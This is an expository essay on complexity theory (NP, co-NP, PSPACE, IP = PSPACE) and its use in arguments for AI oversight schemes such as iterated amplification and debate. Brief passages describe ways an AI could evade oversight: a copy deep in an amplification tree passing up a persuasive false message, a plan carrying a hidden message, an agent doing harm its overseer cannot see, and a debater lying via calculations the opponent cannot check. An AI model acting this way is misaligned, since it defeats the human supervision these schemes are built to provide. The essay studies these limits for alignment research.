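# Complexity theory in AI alignment strategy, from amplification and debate to automated researchers

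## What complexity theory says about checking and finding answers

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. A large part of it is supervision, which means telling a system during training which of its outputs are good. This gets harder as systems learn to do things their supervisors cannot. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several ways to supervise such systems. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a human who answers questions with the help of several copies of that model. In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. In recursive reward modeling, humans evaluate each new agent with help from the agent they trained before it. Under more recent plans, AI systems would do alignment research and humans would evaluate it.

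All of these plans work only if judging an output takes less effort or ability than producing it. This is the checking claim, and its proponents often say that "evaluation is easier than generation". Many have supported it with computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory and other resources needed to solve them.

In the simplest form of supervision, demonstration, a person writes the answer and the model imitates it, so the person has to be able to do the task. If the person instead judges outputs, by scoring them or picking the better of two, the model can learn to produce answers that the person could only recognize as good, much as a weak chess player can recognize a checkmate she would never have found. In assisted judging, another AI system helps, for instance by pointing out errors, and the person may then be able to judge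 outputs that unaided people can't. How much more a person can supervise by judging than by demonstrating depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one, and for which tasks.

### Polynomial time, P, NP and witnesses

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length $n$ of the input, taking the worst input of each length. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it needs at most about $n^k$ steps for some fixed power $k$, and theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short witness, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an imaginary machine that guesses the witness, then checks it.

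Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 add up to 9. The pair 4 and 5 is a witness, which we can check with one addition. Without a witness, we can try every subset of the six numbers, and there are $2^6 = 64$. With 60 numbers, checking a witness takes at most 59 additions, but there are $2^{60}$ subsets, or about $10^{18}$. A computer that tried a billion subsets a second could need 36 years.

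In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni found a faster method than brute force. It splits the 60 numbers into two halves, lists the $2^{30}$ sums that each half can make, sorts the lists, and looks for two entries, one from each list, that add up to the target. This takes on the order of $10^9$ steps, ignoring the extra steps for sorting, and a laptop can do it. The method narrowed the gap between finding an answer and checking one by speeding up the search, while checking remained as hard as before.

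Strictly, P and NP concern yes-or-no questions, but for a problem like this one, a fast way to answer yes or no could also be used to find the subset quickly. We remove each number in turn and ask whether the remaining numbers can still make 9, putting the number back if they can't. They can without 3 and 34, but not if we also remove 4, so 4 goes back. After we do the same for 12, 5 and 2, we have asked six questions and only 4 and 5 are left.

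Subset-sum is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. There are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group can be checked by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

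### What P ≠ NP would imply

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem by itself needs no witness. If P ≠ NP, then at least one problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm, and therefore neither does subset-sum or any other NP-complete problem.

P ≠ NP is a statement about worst cases and about how running time grows with input size. If it is true, every fast algorithm for subset-sum fails on some lists, but one might still succeed on nearly all the lists that anyone cares about. It also doesn't imply that finding a solution takes exponential time, because a problem whose fastest algorithm takes $n^{\log n}$ steps, far fewer than exponential, is still outside P. It implies nothing about the running time at any particular input size. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs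 that do well on the problems people actually have.

A more basic limit on the checking claim is that NP, by definition, contains only problems whose witnesses are easy to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an essay from an online forum on AI and rationality, concludes that P ≠ NP supports only the modest claim that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy. Its counterexample outside NP is a program that halts, which is easy to write but impossible to recognize in general. One reply to the essay argues that P ≠ NP is a stronger statement than this. If one fixes the yes-or-no problem and allows any valid form of evidence, checking can never be harder than finding, because the checker could ignore the evidence and run the finder's algorithm. P ≠ NP adds that for some problems with easily checked evidence, no method of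 finding the answer is feasible.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't reduce the supervisor's difficulty. Neither the definition of NP nor a proof that P ≠ NP would establish whether "write a sound research plan" is a task with easily checked evidence.

### Claims that something does not exist

When the answer to a subset-sum question is no, there is sometimes a short proof. For example, if all the numbers are even and the target is 9, no subset works because a sum of even numbers is always even. In general, though, nobody knows of short evidence that would convince a checker, because "no subset works" is a claim about all $2^n$ subsets. Problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses form the class co-NP, which most complexity theorists expect to differ from NP. If it does, then P ≠ NP as well.

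The claim "this plan has no flaw" has the same form. A flaw, once someone points it out, can serve as a short witness that the plan is bad, but the claim that there are no flaws covers everything that might be wrong with the plan. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Even if there is no message, seeing the plan does not make that easy to verify.

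Logicians have studied this difficulty for Boolean formulas, in which variables are true or false. Resolution is a standard system for proving that a formula has no solution. It derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x", and repeats this kind of step until it reaches a contradiction. For some formulas, even the shortest such proof is exponentially long. When a short proof does exist, finding it may still be infeasible. Atserias and Müller showed in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that finding a proof within a polynomial factor of the shortest is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). Their theorem concerns the worst case and a single proof system, but it means that a sound plan cannot be assumed to come with a proof of soundness that someone can find.

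Many questions about plans and opponents mix "there is" with "for all". If $R$ is a test that runs in polynomial time, a problem in NP asks whether some $w$ passes the test for a given input $x$, written $\exists w\, R(x,w)$, and a problem in co-NP asks whether every $w$ passes, written $\forall w\, R(x,w)$. A security engineer may want to know whether some defense $u$ works against every attack $v$, written $\exists u\, \forall v\, R(x,u,v)$. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for all" gives another level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes with NP and co-NP at its first level.

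If the number of alternations may grow with the input, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One such problem is deciding whether the player to move in a given position of the board game Hex can force a win. This means the player has a move such that, for every reply, they have another move, and so on until they win. A computer can settle the question by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the memory for the next, though the number of lines is astronomical. NEXP lies above PSPACE and contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a witness that takes exponential time to check and would be too long for a human to read.

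### Checkers who use chance and ask questions

The smallest extension of witness checking is to let the checker use random numbers. MA is the class of problems in which one written proof can convince a randomized polynomial-time checker that errs only with small probability. It is named after the wizard Merlin, who writes the proof and may have unlimited computing power, and King Arthur, who checks the proof and does not trust Merlin.

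Random checks can take little computation. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1977 that one can check whether an $n$-by-$n$ matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$ by picking a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, and a wrong $C$ passes at most half the time, so twenty repetitions reduce the chance to at most about one in a million. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch describes OpenAI's proof of November 2026 that an arithmetic circuit needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions to compute the product. This proves a gap between checking and finding for that model of computation, but the gap is narrow, since $n^{2.25}$ is only ten times $n^2$ at $n = 10{,}000$.

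In an interactive proof, the checker, now called the verifier, also asks the prover questions. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability, and any prover must have only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

Conversation makes a striking difference to claims of non-existence. Suppose the prover asserts that a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses (each clause an "or" of three variables or their negations) has no solution. The verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial $P$, writing 1 for true, 0 for false, $1-x$ for "not $x$", and multiplication for "and". The number of solutions is then

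$$\sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n \in \{0,1\}} P(x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

and the prover's assertion is that this sum is 0. There are $2^n$ terms, too many for the verifier to add. So it asks for the sum with $x_1$ left open, which is a polynomial $g(x_1)$ in one variable, and checks that $g(0) + g(1)$ equals the asserted total. Then it picks a random number $r_1$, puts it in place of $x_1$, and asks the prover to justify the value $g(r_1)$ in the same way, with $x_2$ left open. After $n$ rounds no sum remains, and the verifier computes $P(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ itself.

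A prover who lied about the total has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree at most $m$ agree at no more than $m$ points, so the wrong polynomial almost always gives a wrong value at the random number, and the prover must defend that value in the next round. If all arithmetic is done modulo a prime $p$ larger than $2^n$, the lie goes undetected with probability at most $nm/p$, which is less than one in $10^{25}$ for 100 variables and 400 clauses.

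Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE. Interactive proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can compute the best prover's replies, so IP = PSPACE. The verifier's protection against false claims does not depend on the prover being honest or having limited computing power, but an honest prover needs enough power to compute sums with exponentially many terms. Polynomial-time debate also reaches PSPACE, using two competing provers and a judge who needs no random numbers.

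A verifier can cross-examine two provers who cooperate but cannot communicate once the questions begin. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that such a verifier can check every problem in NEXP, a result known as MIP = NEXP. The verifier asks about a few places in the exponentially long witness, without reading the whole thing, and tests whether the answers are consistent. If the provers can coordinate during the questioning, they are in effect a single prover, and the verifier can check only problems in PSPACE.

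Complexity theorists also study machines with an oracle, a black box that answers a certain kind of question in one step. Some models of debate use an oracle for human judgement, which nobody can write down as a program. A theorem about ordinary machines may not hold once they have an oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay built one oracle with which P = NP and another with which P ≠ NP. In 1988 Fortnow and Michael Sipser built one with which some problems in co-NP have no interactive proof. The protocol above does not carry over to machines with an oracle because its first step rewrites the formula as a polynomial, and a black box has no formula to rewrite. So IP = PSPACE does not automatically apply to questions whose answers depend on human judgement.

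### The state of the question after October 2026

P versus NP is open, and mathematicians have not even proved that P differs from PSPACE. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it tried. Aaronson (2026) noted in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* that the solutions did not include a proof of P ≠ NP or of some weaker separations. In November Anthropic released a machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for polynomials computed by additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains that the proof does not carry over to P ≠ NP, because circuits that use only these operations may be much weaker than ordinary computation. He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect a person or a machine to prove it in his lifetime.

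The best estimate of the size of the gap has changed. The standard test case is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula like the one above has a solution. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. On October 26, 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation, and Anthropic released its own within hours. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), an article on a Turkish technology site, reports that each company's model found its result on October 16, and that Anthropic's did so without human input.

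The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which the hypothesis had ruled out. With logarithms to base 2, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 4.5 for a million variables and reaches 10 only at $2^{100}$ variables.

Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, turned this into a general statement about checking and finding. If a standard multitape machine can guess and check a witness in $t$ steps, then an ordinary machine can decide whether a witness exists in $2^{O(t/\sqrt{\log t})}$ steps. Earlier work had improved only the constant in the general bound of $2^{O(t)}$. The new bound is false for machines with a random oracle, so it also illustrates the trouble with oracles.

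The saving is not useful for every problem. According to Fortnow, subset-sum on $n$ numbers still takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, so a list of 60 numbers is as hard as it was in September. The bound of Strassle and Subercaseaux does not help, because $t$ includes the time to read the list. In hard lists, each of the $n$ numbers has about $n$ binary digits, so $t$ is at least about $n^2$. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the saving does carry over to some graph problems, such as Independent Set, which asks for many vertices with no edge between them. No such transfer is known for problems that require the chosen vertices to be connected.

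Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm has almost no practical effect. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT instances with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Impagliazzo told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that almost nobody outside his field would notice any immediate consequences.

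Most of the theory needs only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which states that no algorithm solves formulas of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, and many lower bounds that rested on the old one still hold with a slightly smaller exponent.

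An argument about AI supervision that relied only on P ≠ NP is therefore unaffected, but one that needed a fully exponential gap for 3-SAT now rests on a false premise. Confidence in P ≠ NP may still be affected. Gasarch had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other conjectures about the difficulty of finding answers, largely because many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. AI systems overturned all three in one month. The failure to find fast algorithms is also part of the case for P ≠ NP. The other part, which Gasarch finds more compelling, is that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. No comparable argument supported the three overturned conjectures.

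### Theorem, analogy and slogan

Alignment writers' appeals to these results vary considerably in strength and can be sorted into three grades. An appeal counts as a theorem if it applies a proved result under stated assumptions. A reader must be able to list those assumptions (the class of problems, the powers of the checker and the provers, how well the provers play, what any oracle does) and ask whether each holds for the AI system in question. A proof that a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE is valid mathematics, but applying it to a tired human judge and two trained models requires an argument that they resemble the judge and the provers in the proof.

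An analogy uses a result as a suggestive model, as when an author lets polynomial time stand for what a human can follow. Such analogies are often productive, but the author needs to label them as analogies and say which features are supposed to carry over, so that an experiment could show that they do not. "Evaluation is easier than generation" is a slogan when it isn't attached to a class of tasks. A reader can recognize a slogan by picking a task where checking looks hard, such as confirming that a large program has no security holes, and asking whether the claim is meant to cover it. If the text doesn't make that clear, complexity theory cannot support the claim. The claim may still be true of many tasks, but the support has to come from evidence about those tasks.

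## 2016 to 2018: Iterated amplification and the assumption that tasks can be split

Iterated amplification began as a thought experiment by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. In January 2016 he imagined a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this tree of people HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as a precise way to specify what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for.

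HCH can solve the subset-sum problem even though no copy of Hugh does much work. Suppose Hugh has to say whether some of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 add up to 9. He asks one copy whether the last five numbers can make 6, which covers the subsets that include 3, and another copy whether they can make 9, which covers the rest. He answers yes if either copy does. Each copy splits its own question in the same way until, after six levels, no numbers are left and the copies only check whether their target is 0. The bottom level has 64 copies, or $2^{60}$ if the list has 60 numbers, but each copy does at most one subtraction and reads at most two answers. The tree can also establish that no subset works, although there may be no short witness for that, so Hugh has to trust his copies when both answer no.

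Ought, a research organization that studied how people can divide up thinking, reviews this and related schemes in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. In Ought's version, each worker has 15 minutes and can call on other workers, up to a limit on their total number. HCH is the case with no limit. A worker can't read a book in 15 minutes, so Ought adds pointers, labels that a worker can pass on without opening what they refer to. In a variant called strong HCH, a worker can also send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted.

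### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Nobody can build HCH, but a model might learn to approximate it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train one, aimed at tasks such as managing the security of a large computer network, where a person can neither do the job nor judge how well someone else is doing it. They call the human $H$ and the model $X$, and write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for $H$ working with several copies of $X$. Four processes run at the same time:

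1. $H$ receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of $X$ answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ combines what it has heard into a final answer, and the system records every step.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to predict which subquestions $H$ asks and what final answer $H$ gives.
3. $H'$ takes the human's place and, with copies of $X$, answers a much larger number of questions.
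4. $X$ learns to give the same answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ correctly answers only the easiest questions, which need no help. $X$ learns those answers. $H$ can then rely on $X$ for them and answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ also learns. $X$ is always imitating a system a little better than itself. If all goes well, it eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. The full tree never runs, because each round of training involves only one level of splitting, and $X$ may arrive at its answers in a completely different way from the team.

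### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. One used a permutation $\sigma$, a reshuffling of 64 items that moves item $x$ to position $\sigma(x)$, and the model had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 reshuffles. To find $\sigma^{13}(x)$, the position after 13 reshuffles, $H$ asks $X$ for $y = \sigma^6(x)$, asks $X$ for $\sigma^6(y)$, and looks up where one more reshuffle sends the result. $X$ learned to do six reshuffles from examples in which $H$ combined two sets of three, and $H$ can do three alone by looking up $\sigma$ three times.

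The other puzzles were to evaluate a variable defined by a chain of assignments, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and identify which tree in a forest a point belongs to. In every puzzle, a hard-coded algorithm took the human's place as $H$ and split each question according to a fixed recipe.

$X$ learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained by ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. The supervised model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 calls to the hard-coded algorithm (for the chain of assignments) and 24,000 (for distances in a network). Amplification roughly doubled the computation per question, because producing each training answer meant running $X$ and $H'$ three to ten times.

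The method reduced the expert's work. $X$ needed slightly more training steps than under supervised learning, but $H'$ and the copies of $X$ produced the answers it trained on. This would matter a great deal if the expert were a person. The reduction depended on a programmer who already knew a correct way to split each puzzle. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments did not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which humans might do it. They expected realistic tasks to need far more calls. A designer would also have to ensure that the training questions covered every subquestion that might come up, which was easy for the puzzles.

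### What the decomposition assumption requires

The case for applying amplification to real work rests on what Christiano and colleagues call the key assumption, that a human can coordinate several copies of $X$ to perform better than one. The gain can be small, because if ten copies together do 10% better than one, $X$ can learn to match them and the next round starts from there. As support, they note that human organizations often outperform individuals. Unlike people in an organization, the copies have no office politics, and they can work one after another. In the main example, $H$ could compare two designs for a transit system by splitting the task into questions about cost, usefulness and risk, and then into narrower ones about particular routes, construction and maintenance.

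A gain in one round does not guarantee a gain in the next, as Christiano showed with a small proof in 2016. In his example, a person's brain contains a random function that others can evaluate only by reading the input to that person, one bit per second. If an amplification procedure lasts $N$ seconds, no number of copies or rounds is enough to find the function's value on an input of $N+1$ bits. He thought the limit would be serious only if the function held information about how to act effectively.

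He also described a less artificial difficulty. Suppose each copy of $H$ works for one day and has never seen calculus, and the tree has to write a very good textbook on general relativity. It may be impossible to teach $H$ the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, none of which understands the theory on its own, and they would still have to write correct sentences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a similar point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), where the bottleneck is also that each copy runs for at most a day. Ought observes that recursion with pointers can carry out any computer program, with each worker performing a single step. But the difficulty remains, because someone still has to find a program that writes the textbook.

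Christiano and colleagues make a stronger claim when they explain why so few calls to $H$ were enough. They write that performing a decomposition is "strictly easier" than solving the task without $X$. Decomposing is by definition never harder, because anyone who can solve a task alone can "decompose" it by asking no subquestions. But this doesn't justify the general claim, since it doesn't show that decomposing is easier for any particular task, or easy enough for a person to do. A fluent translator may know which of two phrasings is right and have no idea how to divide that judgement into parts. The key assumption is a hypothesis that experiments with people could test.

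### Where splitting meets checking

The decomposition assumption differs from the checking claim. In the permutation puzzle, $H$ uses $X$'s answer $y$ without checking it and would not detect an error. The answer is reliable only because $X$ learned it from a system that was already reliable on shorter sequences of reshuffles. Conversely, someone may be able to check an answer without being able to split the task, like the weak chess player who recognizes a checkmate.

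In 2016 Christiano wrote that the apparent gap in difficulty between evaluating an argument and solving a problem from scratch is probably superficial, because a group that can evaluate arguments will also find it much easier to create them. In the extreme case of HCH, with no limit on the number of copies, the tree can try every argument up to a given length and keep one that passes, so whether P equals NP makes no difference to HCH.

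Checking matters once subanswers can be wrong. In the network puzzle, $H$ asks $X$ for the first step on the shortest route from one point to another and compares it with a second suggestion, which is either from $X$ or picked at random from the neighbouring points. $H$ can confirm for itself that both suggestions are neighbours of the starting point. To decide which is closer to the destination, it has to ask $X$ for the distances, so the check depends partly on the model that $H$ is checking.

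Ought warns that one wrong answer in the middle of the tree can spoil the result if the workers who receive it are not careful, and that the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of workers. If each worker independently makes a mistake 1% of the time and any mistake is fatal, a tree of 100 workers succeeds 37% of the time and a tree of 1,000 succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Some errors may also spread easily. A copy deep in the tree could ignore its question and send back an urgent message with a persuasive argument, which the copies above might pass on even if it was wrong. Preventing this depends on the checking claim, that $H$ can recognize bad subanswers.

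Amplification depends on checking even more if $X$ learns from rewards. The 2018 experiments trained $X$ to imitate, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead train $X$ to get high scores from $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. In 2016 Christiano guessed that a version of HCH trained with rewards could probably be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it, and that a version trained by prediction probably could not. The version he thought more competitive therefore requires $H$, with help, to judge what $X$ produces. This leads to what he called the informed oversight problem, in which the overseer needs to find out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. Otherwise the agent has no incentive to use knowledge that the overseer lacks, and it may do harm that the overseer cannot see.

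### Amplification as recursion

The link between amplification and complexity classes comes from *AI safety via debate*, published five months before the experiments. In it, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, which they had found while trying to understand amplification better. They noted that the two methods match two definitions of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth.

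The recursion gives PSPACE when $H$ is replaced with a polynomial-time algorithm, every question stays short, and the tree has at most polynomially many levels. Such a tree can decide whether the player to move in Hex can force a win. For each possible move, $H$ sends a copy the question of whether the opponent can force a win from the resulting position, and it outputs yes if at least one copy returns no. The tree has no more levels than the board has cells. A computer can also work through any such tree one branch at a time, reusing its memory as it does for lines of play in Hex, so these trees can solve only problems in PSPACE. Later variants of HCH with extra features reach larger classes.

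This theorem describes an ideal tree in which $H$ makes no mistakes and every copy answers exactly as the levels below it would. It does not imply that a trained $X$, which is a network of fixed size that answers quickly, can reproduce the output of an exponentially large tree. The theorem also assumes a way to split the problem. Hex has a rule for splitting any position into simpler ones, and every problem in PSPACE has a similar recursion, but nobody has such a rule for writing a textbook or assessing a transit system. Christiano wrote in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he aimed to start with weak agents that are not internally pursuing anything harmful and to combine them without introducing such pursuits. The theorem does not show that this is possible, because a complexity class describes only which questions the combined system could answer.

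Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". They do not expect practical learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE, and they describe the equivalence between debate and amplification as far from exact. Their analogy to recursion supports a limited point in favour of amplification, that a weak supervisor does not by itself restrict the method to problems whose answers the supervisor could check alone.

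In comparing amplification with debate, Irving and colleagues divide $H$'s work between a Questioner, which produces the subquestions, and a Checker, which turns the subanswers into a final answer. In standard amplification, both learn by imitating humans, so a human has to be able to think of questions that would expose a false answer. They state this as the assumption that lying is harder than questioning a lie. If good questions are too hard for people to find, Irving and colleagues suggest training the Questioner as an opponent of the model that answers, which makes amplification much more like debate.

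## May 2018: Debate and the PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train systems on questions whose answers a person could not check alone. Like amplification, debate narrows a large question to one a person can handle. The two debaters do the narrowing, and each gains by steering towards the point where the other is wrong.

### The game and its central claim

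Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, usually with instructions to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. The same network can play both sides and improve by playing against itself, as DeepMind's program AlphaZero did at Go. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, because it has learned to choose answers it could defend in one.

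Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind again. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because the debate has to follow a single line of argument. All the points for and against every destination would form an enormous tree, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters gave their strongest reply at every turn.

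According to Irving and colleagues, the usefulness of debate depends on one central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. The claim requires less of the judge than the checking claim does, because the judge only has to settle the dispute left at the end, not recognize a good answer. But the opponent also has to find the flaw and lead the judge to it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published six months later, questions whether the claim holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check.

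### From demonstration to longer debates

To study which questions debate could answer in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. $H$ reads the question $q$ and what the debaters have written, and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".

If $H$ answers alone, it can solve only problems in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to demonstration, where a model imitates answers a person can already give. If Alice may show $H$ one statement $x$, the answer is "yes" when $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning that some statement makes $H$ accept. This is the definition of NP, with $x$ as the witness, and they compare it to training a model on human judgements of its behaviour.

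If Bob can reply with a statement $y$, the answer is "yes" when $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, meaning that Alice can make a statement that $H$ accepts whatever Bob replies. Questions of this form are in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Proofs, Games, and Alternation* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) gives an example from the same level in which Bob moves first. Alice claims that no smaller circuit computes the same function as a given circuit. Bob offers a smaller one, and Alice replies with an input on which the two circuits give different outputs. $H$ only has to run both circuits on that input. Without Alice's reply, $H$ might have to compare them on every possible input.

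Each further statement moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. Nobody has proved that these levels differ. Bun (2023), in *PH via oracles, alternation*, notes that if P = NP, the polynomial hierarchy equals P. In that case, no debate of fixed length could settle anything that $H$ could not settle alone.

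### Why long debates reach PSPACE

Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues states that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge $H$ such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. Their proof is two sentences long because it cites a textbook result that every problem in PSPACE has a formula of the kind above. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer had published the mathematics in *Alternation* in 1981, and Barrington and Maciel give a version that already reads like a debate.

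Take a program that solves the problem with polynomial memory. A snapshot of the program records its entire state at one moment. If a snapshot takes $m$ bits, there are at most $2^m$ different ones. A program that stops never repeats a snapshot, because it would then loop forever. It therefore stops within $2^m$ steps. We can have it clear its memory before it outputs "yes", so that there is only one "yes" snapshot. The answer is then "yes" exactly when the program gets from its starting snapshot to the "yes" snapshot in at most $2^m$ steps.

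Alice claims that it does. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice writes down the snapshot halfway through the run.
2. Bob disputes either the first half of the run or the second.
3. Alice writes down the snapshot halfway through the disputed part, and Bob again disputes one half.
4. After $m$ rounds, the disputed part is a single step. $H$ checks whether the program's rules lead from one snapshot to the next.

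If the true answer is "yes", Alice can write down the real snapshots, and whatever Bob disputes is true. If the true answer is "no", then whatever midpoint Alice names, the program fails to make at least one of the two half-journeys in the time allowed, and Bob disputes that one. So the debater on the side of the truth can always win. Alice's choices are the "there is" parts of the formula and Bob's are the "for all" parts, which gives

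$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots).$$

A program whose snapshots take 1,000 bits might run for $2^{1000}$ steps, but a debate about its output needs only 1,000 rounds. Debates of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can search all lines of play one at a time, as it can for Hex.

### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting the primes up to a given limit. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to her total. Bob picks a half where her number is wrong, and she has to split that half in the same way.

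| Disputed range | Alice's total | Lower half | Upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 | 3 (truth: 2) | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 | 2 (truth: 1) | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 (truth: 0) | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 (truth: 0) | 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge has done four additions and has one number left to test. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, for instance by claiming that 9 is prime, but she could not have avoided making one, because correct counts for the two halves always add up to the correct total. If she had said six and split it correctly, every half Bob could dispute would have been right.

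For numbers up to $2^{200}$, the debate takes 200 rounds and ends with a single primality test. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes directly would need on the order of $2^{100}$ steps. The interactive proof for unsatisfiable formulas catches the same kind of lie, a wrong total over exponentially many cases. The verifier in that proof exposes the lie by using random numbers, whereas the debate relies on Bob to expose it.

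### What the theorem assumes

To do this, Bob must know which half is wrong, so he must be able to count primes in enormous ranges himself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and use it perfectly. Suppose Bob cannot count the primes and picks halves at random, while Alice makes sure that only one half is wrong each time. He then finds the false claim about the number 15 in one debate out of 16 on average. With numbers up to $2^{200}$ he would almost never succeed, because Alice escapes if he picks a correct half even once in 200 choices.

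This is why Theorem 1 cannot establish the central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". No task is harder than another for debaters with unlimited computing power, so the claim has substance only when their power is limited. In an online discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues, a commenter described how a limited debater might lie safely. If Alice has time to prepare, she could run a long calculation that Bob has not run and cannot repeat during the debate, and then misreport the result. Theoretical work from 2020 onwards examines which debates honest debaters with limited power can still win.

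The theorem also lets us choose the judge to suit the problem. For the primes, $H$ has to add and test whether a number is prime, and for Go it has to know the rules and count the score. One judge could serve for all of PSPACE if every question were written as a formula of the kind shown above, but translating a question into such a formula requires a program that defines the right answer. No such program exists for "Should we interview Eve?", which Irving and colleagues give as an example of a question for debate.

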